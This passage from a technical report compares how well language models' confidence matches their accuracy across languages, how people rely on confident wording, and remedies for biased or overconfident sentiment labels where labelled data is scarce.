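Llama 3 is far better calibrated in English than in the other languages. Among those others, the amount of data makes almost no difference, and calibration is slightly worse in the high-resource languages. Aya, a model designed for many languages, is better calibrated in high-resource languages by about five points. The low-resource group includes Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian, which have a lot of web text, so the comparison is a weak test of how real scarcity affects calibration.

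Aya was overconfident in every language, while Llama 3 was mostly underconfident outside English. Llama 3's high expected calibration error (ECE) in other languages is therefore not evidence that scarce data makes models overconfident.

Some of the Llama 3 figures also look inconsistent. In Chinese, the paper gives an ECE of 41.9%, an accuracy of 23.1% and an AUROC of about 51%. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. When confidence is that far off and barely separates right answers from wrong ones, the Brier score should be about 0.35 or higher, but the paper gives 0.20. Aya's figures don't have this problem, so its five-point difference is the more reliable result.

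A reading test in 122 languages gives more support to scarce training data as an explanation. Llama 3's confidence tended to separate right answers from wrong ones better in languages that appear more in Common Crawl, with a rank correlation of 0.66. *Shared Doubt* (2026), which compares six languages, likewise found that its confidence estimates worked best in English and less well in languages that are less related to English and have a smaller presumed share of the pretraining data. Those two properties tend to occur together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

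Pretraining on more languages may also help. ECE was 5.5 points higher in other languages than in English for Qwen2.5, which was trained on 29 languages, but only 1.6 points higher for Qwen3, which was trained on 119. Qwen3 also had twice as much pretraining text and other improvements, so the extra languages may not be the reason.

A model's errors can be detectable even in languages where its accuracy is poor. Datta and colleagues tested methods for detecting wrong answers in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Accuracy often fell several times more than error detection did when the models worked in a language other than English. The most successful method trained a small classifier on the model's internal values, using answers in the same language already marked right or wrong. A classifier trained only on English did poorly in the other languages. A model's internal values may therefore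 contain information about its mistakes in Bengali that is missing from its output probabilities, but extracting it requires labelled Bengali answers.

### Confident wording and people's reliance on it

Chatbot users usually see words rather than probabilities. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied confident wording in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They gave GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1 about 7,500 exam questions per language, with examples in the prompt showing how to express certainty or doubt. Crowdworkers who reported advanced proficiency in the language then sorted GPT-4o's phrases into weak, moderate and strong, and classifiers trained on their judgments sorted Llama's.

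The models partly followed the habits of each language. GPT-4o used strong phrases in 80% of its Mandarin answers and 42% of its English ones, and weak phrases such as "I think" in 59% of its Japanese answers. The researchers call the share of strongly worded answers that are wrong the overconfidence rate. This table compares this rate with the share of all answers that were wrong.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
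|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: all answers wrong | 19.0% | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4o: strongly worded answers wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: all answers wrong | 40.6% | 62.8% | 77.0% | 68.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: strongly worded answers wrong | 38.0% | 62.7% | 76.8% | 69.6% |
| People relying on strongly worded answers | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |

GPT-4o was wrong less often when it used strong phrases than it was overall, while Llama's strong phrases gave almost no indication of whether an answer was correct. Llama's overconfidence rate is twice as high in German as in English mainly because it got far more German questions wrong, not because it worded its errors more confidently. Its German accuracy was below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests a problem with the prompt or the answer format.

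To measure reliance, the researchers showed bilingual volunteers hard geography questions and the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...". The volunteers chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up themselves. They relied on answers more often in Japanese than in English, whatever the phrase, even when it expressed doubt. GPT-4o's more cautious Japanese wording therefore protects users from overreliance less than it seems to.

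Rathi and colleagues multiply the reliance rate by the overconfidence rate to estimate how often someone would accept a wrong but strongly worded answer. For GPT-4o, the estimate is 7.5% in English (0.663 × 11.3%) and 11.7% in Japanese (0.789 × 14.9%). The estimates are rough because the overconfidence rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography trivia. The calculation also assumes that people can't tell when a confident answer is wrong. All five languages have plenty of data, so the study provides no evidence about languages with little data.

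The volunteers also saw plain answers with no phrase about certainty, and according to the researchers, people tend to rely on these even more than on strongly worded ones. If that holds for classification, an analyst who sees only "negative" beside a Tamil review may trust that label more than the model's accuracy justifies.

### From knowledge questions to sentiment labels

All of the evidence from Huang and colleagues comes from exam questions, as do the error rates in the study of confident wording. Zhou and colleagues and Datta and colleagues also used other tests, but none involved sentiment. In all these studies, a model may be wrong because it doesn't know a fact, whereas a review usually contains everything needed to label it. A model's low confidence in a Yoruba exam answer could therefore come from missing knowledge, and the same model might be more accurate and better calibrated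 on a simple Yoruba review.

Hossen and colleagues tested whether a small model's low confidence identifies errors that a larger one would correct, and the results varied widely by task. The AUROC was 70.5% for topic labels, 61.2% for reading comprehension and 51.0% for knowledge questions. The knowledge questions are an extreme case, because the small models got only 15% to 21% of them right. Still, a model's confidence on exam questions is a poor guide to its confidence when labeling text.

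On the sentiment and emotion tests, which have no parallel items, the 25 decision models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 10.4%, the third highest of 17 kinds of task. That figure doesn't show whether the models were too confident or too cautious, and small tests inflate it. Overconfidence should hardly grow outside English if sentiment behaves like topic labels, but the growth could be several times the average if it behaves like inference.

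Sentiment labels also differ from exam answers because readers can disagree about them. A model that knows the one right answer to an exam question can reasonably be almost certain. But if a tweet divides Kinyarwanda speakers 60 to 40, even a perfect model would match the majority vote of a three-person panel only about 65% of the time, so its confidence should be about 65%. Part of a model's overconfidence on sentiment may therefore come from treating disputed texts as clear.

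An evaluator can measure overconfidence with the same labelled texts as the language gap:

$$o=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-y_i)$$

Here $c_i$ is the confidence in label $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. At about 80% accuracy, the 95% interval is roughly ±5.5 points for 200 texts and ±2.5 for 1,000. A few hundred texts are enough to detect that a model is ten points overconfident in Swahili, but not to detect an increase of 1.6 points, which Du and colleagues could detect only by averaging over many models, languages and tests.

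## Correcting the errors when labelled data is scarce

Switching to a different model can reduce errors more than labelling thousands of texts to fine-tune the current one. In Tamil, Gemma 4 loses about four points of accuracy before any fine-tuning, while Qwen3.8 still loses about 12 after training on 8,000 Tamil examples. A team needs some labels to check that the new model works. Most of the remedies that take less effort fix only one fault each.

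### Choosing a stronger model

The best evidence on sentiment comes from Indonesia. *Does System One Transfer?* (Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues, 2026) compared models on 100 *NusaX* texts in each of 12 languages (Indonesian, English and ten regional languages). The table shows five of the models. Jev is a commercial decision model from TypeSafe AI, and IndoBERT is an encoder pretrained on Indonesian.

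| Model | Training labels per language | Macro-F1 | Cost per 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | None | 89.0 | About $10 |
| GPT-6 Sol | None | 86.7 | Not reported |
| IndoBERT | 500 | 80.7 | Runs locally |
| Jev | None | 78.3 | Under $0.02 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | None | 72.9 | $6 to $8 |

Claude Opus 5.5 beat the fine-tuned encoder by eight points without any labels. Haiku, a smaller model from the same company, did worse than the encoder, so switching to a chatbot doesn't guarantee improvement. The chatbots may have been trained on *NusaX*, which has been public since 2022, but Opus also led on two newer Indonesian test sets. The scores are averages over all 12 languages, so they don't show how much accuracy each chatbot loses outside English. Anyone could calculate this from the predictions, which have all been released.

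English results are again a poor guide to which model will do best in another language. *XDecideBench* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) compared decision models in 122 languages. On tests with versions in several languages, the best model in English lost to another model by a statistically significant margin in 56 of 232 combinations of test and language. Results on other tasks can mislead too. The model Jev came second on the main set of tests, but on a test of how strongly people express emotions, its probabilities were worse than always predicting the usual mix of answers.

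A team should therefore choose a model by testing the candidates on texts from its own task and in its own language. If none performs well in that language, translating the texts first may help. Translation raised Jev's accuracy by 11.7 points in Buginese, its weakest language, but lowered it in six of the 13 language versions tested.

### Dividing out the label prior

If a model leans towards one label, a team can measure the lean with random words and remove it without any labels. Fei and colleagues divide the probability of each label by its prior. Rescaled to add up to 1, the corrected probability is

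$$q(y)=\frac{P(y\mid x)/\bar P(y)}{\sum_{k}P(k\mid x)/\bar P(k)}$$

Here $x$ is the text and $\bar P(y)$ is the prior of label $y$. Suppose a model assigns a 70% probability of being positive to random Swahili words and 60% to a real review.

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Probability for the review | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Probability divided by prior | 0.86 | 1.33 |
| Corrected probability | 0.39 | 0.61 |

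The model assigned a 70% probability to "positive" before seeing the review and 60% after, so the review was evidence for "negative". The correction therefore changes the label from positive to negative. A text now needs an original probability above 70%, instead of 50%, to count as positive.

The correction treats the labels as equally common. If 80% of a shop's reviews are positive, the correction will produce too many negative labels. Multiplying the ratios by the true shares (0.86 × 0.8 and 1.33 × 0.2) would give the same review a 72% probability of being positive, but the shop can only learn those shares by having people label a sample.

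The choice of words for the empty text matters a great deal. On three English tweet tests, with no solved examples in the prompt, Fei and colleagues raised GPT-J's average macro-F1 from 56.0 to 65.9 by using random words from the tweets. Using "N/A" instead lowered it to 30.9.

Reif and Schwartz tested these corrections on their 279 English tasks:

- The "N/A" method brought little or no gain. In chat models it often lowered accuracy and made the label bias worse.
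- Random words from the task helped considerably when the prompt had few or no solved examples. In chat models with eight or more examples, they mostly failed to help.
- A new method that uses the examples in the prompt worked best with eight or 16 of them. It removes one example at a time, asks the model to label it, and estimates the prior from the answers.
- Fine-tuning on 16 examples raised accuracy and made it more even between classes, but the average probabilities became less even.

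The third method was nearly as accurate as fine-tuning and left less bias on both of the researchers' measures, but its accuracy still differed considerably between classes on some tasks.

Newer models may need such corrections too. A correction from Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also helped the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1. *RBCorr* (2026) compared three methods on the 8-billion-weight version and found that none was best on every dataset. It is therefore worth testing a correction on some labelled texts before relying on it.

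In theory, the correction should help most in languages that a model handles poorly, where the prior has more influence. Reif and Schwartz didn't test this, since all their tasks are in English. The correction can't help when the model misinterprets the text, for example by taking sarcastic praise literally. The correction also requires label probabilities.

### A separate confidence threshold

With tens or hundreds of labelled texts, a team can fit a separate 95% threshold for each language instead of reusing the English one.

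In simulations by Du and colleagues, thresholds fitted on 50, 200 and 500 labelled items gave 93.7%, 94.7% and 94.9% accuracy on new items, averaged over 13 languages, compared with 92.5% for the English threshold. Thresholds fitted on small samples miss the 95% target partly because the method picks the lowest threshold that seems accurate enough, and some thresholds seem so only by luck. For example, if 40 of 50 items pass a threshold and two of those 40 are wrong, the measured accuracy is exactly 95%, but one more error would have made it 92.5%.

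The main drawback of a separate threshold is that people have to check more texts. Only 60% of the Tamil answers meet a threshold that gives 95% accuracy in Tamil. The table applies these figures to 10,000 messages.

| | English threshold | Tamil threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted automatically | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| Wrong among the accepted messages | 800 | 300 |
| Sent to a person | 2,000 | 4,000 |

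The Tamil threshold prevents 500 mistakes, but people have to read 2,000 more messages. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious a mistake is. A team might accept the extra reading for toxicity reports but not for film reviews.

The threshold also has to fit the task. Šuppa and Kopčan set thresholds for a 5% error rate in English and then used them in other languages. On inference, between 7.8% and 12.4% of the accepted answers in German and French were wrong. On intent, the error rate mostly stayed near the target, but Jev accepted only 10.8% of the Swahili requests, compared with 46.8% of the English ones, which left people with far more work.

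For sentiment, a separate threshold may be useful even if overconfidence hasn't grown. On the *NusaX* texts, Jev was four points less overconfident in the regional languages than in Indonesian, contrary to what Fadli and colleagues had predicted. But its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well, so using a threshold to send texts to a person removed fewer errors per text sent.

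### Temperature scaling

If software or people use the confidence figures directly, the figures themselves need correcting. Temperature scaling divides all of a model's label scores by one number, $T$, before turning them into probabilities:

$$p_k(T)=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

This $T$ is separate from the temperature setting that makes a chatbot's wording more or less random. A $T$ above 1 lowers the model's confidence. With $T=2$, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for positive, neutral and negative give probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 instead of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

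The label is still "positive", because dividing every score by the same positive number can't change which one is highest. Every text keeps its label, so accuracy, macro-F1 and the balance between positive and negative errors stay the same. A model that labels too many reviews positive will still do so, but with lower confidence. BiasScore can fall because it depends on the average probabilities, even though the labels are no fairer.

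To choose $T$, a team looks for the value that gives the correct labels the highest probability overall:

$$T^{*}=\arg\min_{T>0}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_{y_i}(T)$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct label of text $i$. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, tried 60 values between 0.05 and 5, then searched more finely around the best one.

Fitting a single number requires few labelled examples, but 50 were too few in Du and colleagues' test. The table gives the average expected calibration error (ECE) for the 25 decision models in the 13 languages other than English.

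| Source of the temperature | ECE |
|---|---|
| No scaling | 4.1% |
| 500 English items | 3.8% |
| 50 items in the language | 4.1% |
| 100 items in the language | 3.5% |
| 200 items in the language | 3.2% |
| 500 items in the language | 2.9% |

The English temperature overcorrected, despite appearing to help slightly. The models went from 2.7 points overconfident on average to 2.1 points underconfident. Scaling also made calibration worse for the two models built on Qwen3.5, raising their calibration error from 4.8% to 8.9% even with 500 items in the language. One temperature can't fix a model that is overconfident on some tasks and too cautious on others, which may be what happened here. A team should therefore compare calibration before and after scaling on texts it didn't use to choose $T$.

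Temperature scaling is less effective for texts whose labels annotators dispute. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) fitted temperatures on single correct labels, then compared the resulting probabilities with how often people chose each label. A calibration gap remained in all nine setups and was much larger for language than for images. The models were small and the annotators spoke English, but the problem probably also affects tests such as the Kinyarwanda tweets, where annotators often disagreed. Teams should keep every annotator's vote as well as the majority label.

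### Training a local classifier

A few hundred labels can also train a small classifier, but it may not beat a decision model that needs none. Fadli and colleagues trained classifiers on 10 to 500 *NusaX* texts in each regional language and compared them with Jev. The simplest, logistic regression on word counts, needed more than 500 labels to match Jev in nine of the ten languages. In Buginese, where Jev scored only 51.4, the same classifier needed 25.

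The result for the nine languages depends on a strict criterion, because the researchers counted a match only when the lower end of the classifier's 95% interval reached Jev's score. With 500 labels, the classifier's average score was already higher than Jev's in Acehnese, Toba Batak (76.0 against 71.9) and Madurese. In Javanese, Jev was well ahead, 87.1 to 73.7.

A team can also combine the two kinds of model by using a local classifier to relabel the texts on which Jev is least confident. On a five-emotion test, Jev scored 62.9 alone and an IndoBERT classifier trained on 3,000 texts per language scored 64.7. When IndoBERT relabelled the 30% of texts with Jev's lowest confidence, the combined score was 67.6. The two models make different mistakes, so each can correct some of the other's. On *NusaX* sentiment, the combination scored only 0.9 points higher than IndoBERT alone, which could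 be due to chance.

### Fine-tuning with thousands of examples

A few thousand examples in a language can help a large model that is weak in it, but they do little for one that is already good at it. Du and colleagues fine-tuned the three base models on 24,000 examples each, varying how many were in the weak language and using English for the rest. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost compared with English.

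| Base model | Language | No examples in the language | 2,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 | Tamil | 19.6 | 13.9 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3.8 | Swahili | 11.9 | 9.2 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3.8 | Thai | 8.2 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3.5 | Tamil | 15.3 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Gemma 4 | Tamil | 4.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Gemma 4 | Swahili | 6.5 | 6.7 | 6.0 |

For Qwen3.8 in Tamil, the first 2,000 examples recovered 5.7 points, and the next 6,000 recovered only 2.0. Gemma 4's changes were all below 1.5 points, which the researchers treat as noise.

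The method of fine-tuning made little difference to accuracy. Most runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training all of Qwen3.8's weights on a mix of 13 languages gave an average accuracy outside English of 80.6% at the best setting, compared with 80.5% with LoRA. At a higher learning rate, the accuracy of full training dropped to 73.9%. A team with little computing power therefore probably loses nothing by using LoRA.

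Some of the examples can come from tasks other than the team's own. With 4,000 Tamil examples, Qwen3.8's average loss was 13.9 points when they covered only intent and topic, and 13.2 when they covered only inference and cause-and-effect questions. But adding 2,000 Tamil examples from those four tasks did not improve Tamil maths or decisions about when to use a tool. Neither the Tamil examples nor the parallel test items covered sentiment, so a team can't assume that examples from other tasks will improve its sentiment labels.

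### Label smoothing

Label smoothing tries to prevent overconfidence during fine-tuning. It sets the target for the correct label slightly below 1 and shares the difference among the other labels:

$$\text{target}(y)=\begin{cases}1-\beta+\beta/K & \text{for the correct label}\\ \beta/K & \text{for every other label}\end{cases}$$

Here $K$ is the number of labels and $\beta$ sets the amount of smoothing. With three labels and $\beta=0.1$, the targets are about 0.93, 0.03 and 0.03. Raising confidence from 93% to 99% does not lower the loss, so training pushes the model less towards extreme confidence in any language.

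Huang and colleagues found that smoothing worked well without any training examples in low-resource languages. When Gemma 2 2B was tuned on OpenHermes, its average calibration error on exam questions in 42 languages was 31.7% without smoothing and 4.4% with it. Accuracy barely changed (37.2% and 37.0%). Calibration improved in all six combinations of model and tuning data that they compared, although the gains on a second, harder exam were often small.

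Du and colleagues report that overconfidence was higher in other languages than in English, and that smoothing widened the gap from 1.1 to 1.8 points. This is weak evidence against smoothing, because the 0.7-point difference is below the one point that the researchers treat as noise.

The two studies also measured different things. If smoothing lowered an overconfident model's confidence by five points in English and four in Tamil without changing its accuracy, the model would become better calibrated in both languages, as Huang and colleagues found. But the difference between the languages would grow by a point, as Du and colleagues found. Smoothing is worth trying if a team is already fine-tuning, as long as the team checks calibration in each language afterwards.

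### Adapting an encoder with unlabelled text

Unlabelled text is much easier to collect than labels, and it can improve an encoder. Belay and colleagues compared AfroXLMR-Social with the encoder they had adapted it from, after fine-tuning both on the same labelled data. The extra pretraining on tweets and news raised the average score in all three tasks:

| Task | Original encoder | Adapted encoder |
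|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 14 languages | 51.4 | 58.2 |
| Emotion, 17 languages | 44.3 | 51.5 |
| Hate speech, 15 languages | 65.2 | 69.8 |

Swahili accounts for about a third of the gain in sentiment scores. Its score rose from 28.3 to 61.4, and pretraining on a much smaller set of unlabelled texts raised it almost as far. The original encoder's training on Swahili may have failed. Without Swahili, the average gain is still a useful 4.8 points. The score rose by 8.8 points in Twi, for which the researchers had fewer than 9,000 unlabelled sentences, but by only 2.3 in Hausa, where it was already high.

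Extra text did not make up for missing labels. The adapted encoder still did very badly in Oromo and Tigrinya, the two languages without *AfriSenti* training labels, even though the collection contains about 93,000 sentences in Oromo and 212,000 in Tigrinya.

### Synthetic training data

A language model can also write the training data. A team could, for example, ask it for 500 negative restaurant reviews in Welsh and train a small classifier on them. Because the team chooses the label before the model writes the text, the model doesn't have to classify anything. If the model labelled existing texts instead, the small classifier would learn the model's lean towards certain labels.

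*Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) uses the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 to write training data in 11 languages for sentiment, topic and intent classification. As its title suggests, it favours using a large model this way over having it classify text directly. *A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compares ways of generating such data for the same three tasks and 11 languages.

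Neither study provides much evidence about languages with very little text. Their low-resource languages are Azerbaijani, Romanian, Slovenian, Telugu and Welsh, and a model that writes acceptable Romanian may write poor Wolof. Their sentiment data also differs between languages. For example, the German texts are mostly about transport, and the Romanian ones are product reviews.

Synthetic texts are likely to be clearer than real ones, since a model asked for a negative review will usually write an obviously negative one. A team should therefore test the classifier on real texts with human labels. It should also check the provider's terms, because some providers forbid using a model's output as training data, as TypeSafe AI does for Jev.

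### Remedies for each fault

The label counts below are for one language and one task. They don't include the separate labelled texts needed to check that a remedy worked.

| Fault | Remedy | Labels needed | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low accuracy | A stronger model | None | About 4 points lost in Tamil and 6 in Swahili with Gemma 4 |
| Low accuracy in a model the team has to keep | Fine-tuning in the language | 2,000 to 8,000 | About 12 points lost in Tamil with Qwen3.8 |
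| Positive or negative skew | Dividing out the label prior | None, or 8 to 16 with the prompt's own examples | Uneven accuracy between classes, and misread irony |
| Overconfidence | Temperature scaling | 200 to 500 | Calibration error of about 3%, with every wrong label unchanged |
| Too many errors above the threshold | A threshold for each language | 200 to 500 | About 5% errors, with 40% of Tamil answers left for a person |
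| Inflated test score | A new test of native text | At least 200 | An uncertainty of about ±5.5 points at 80% accuracy |
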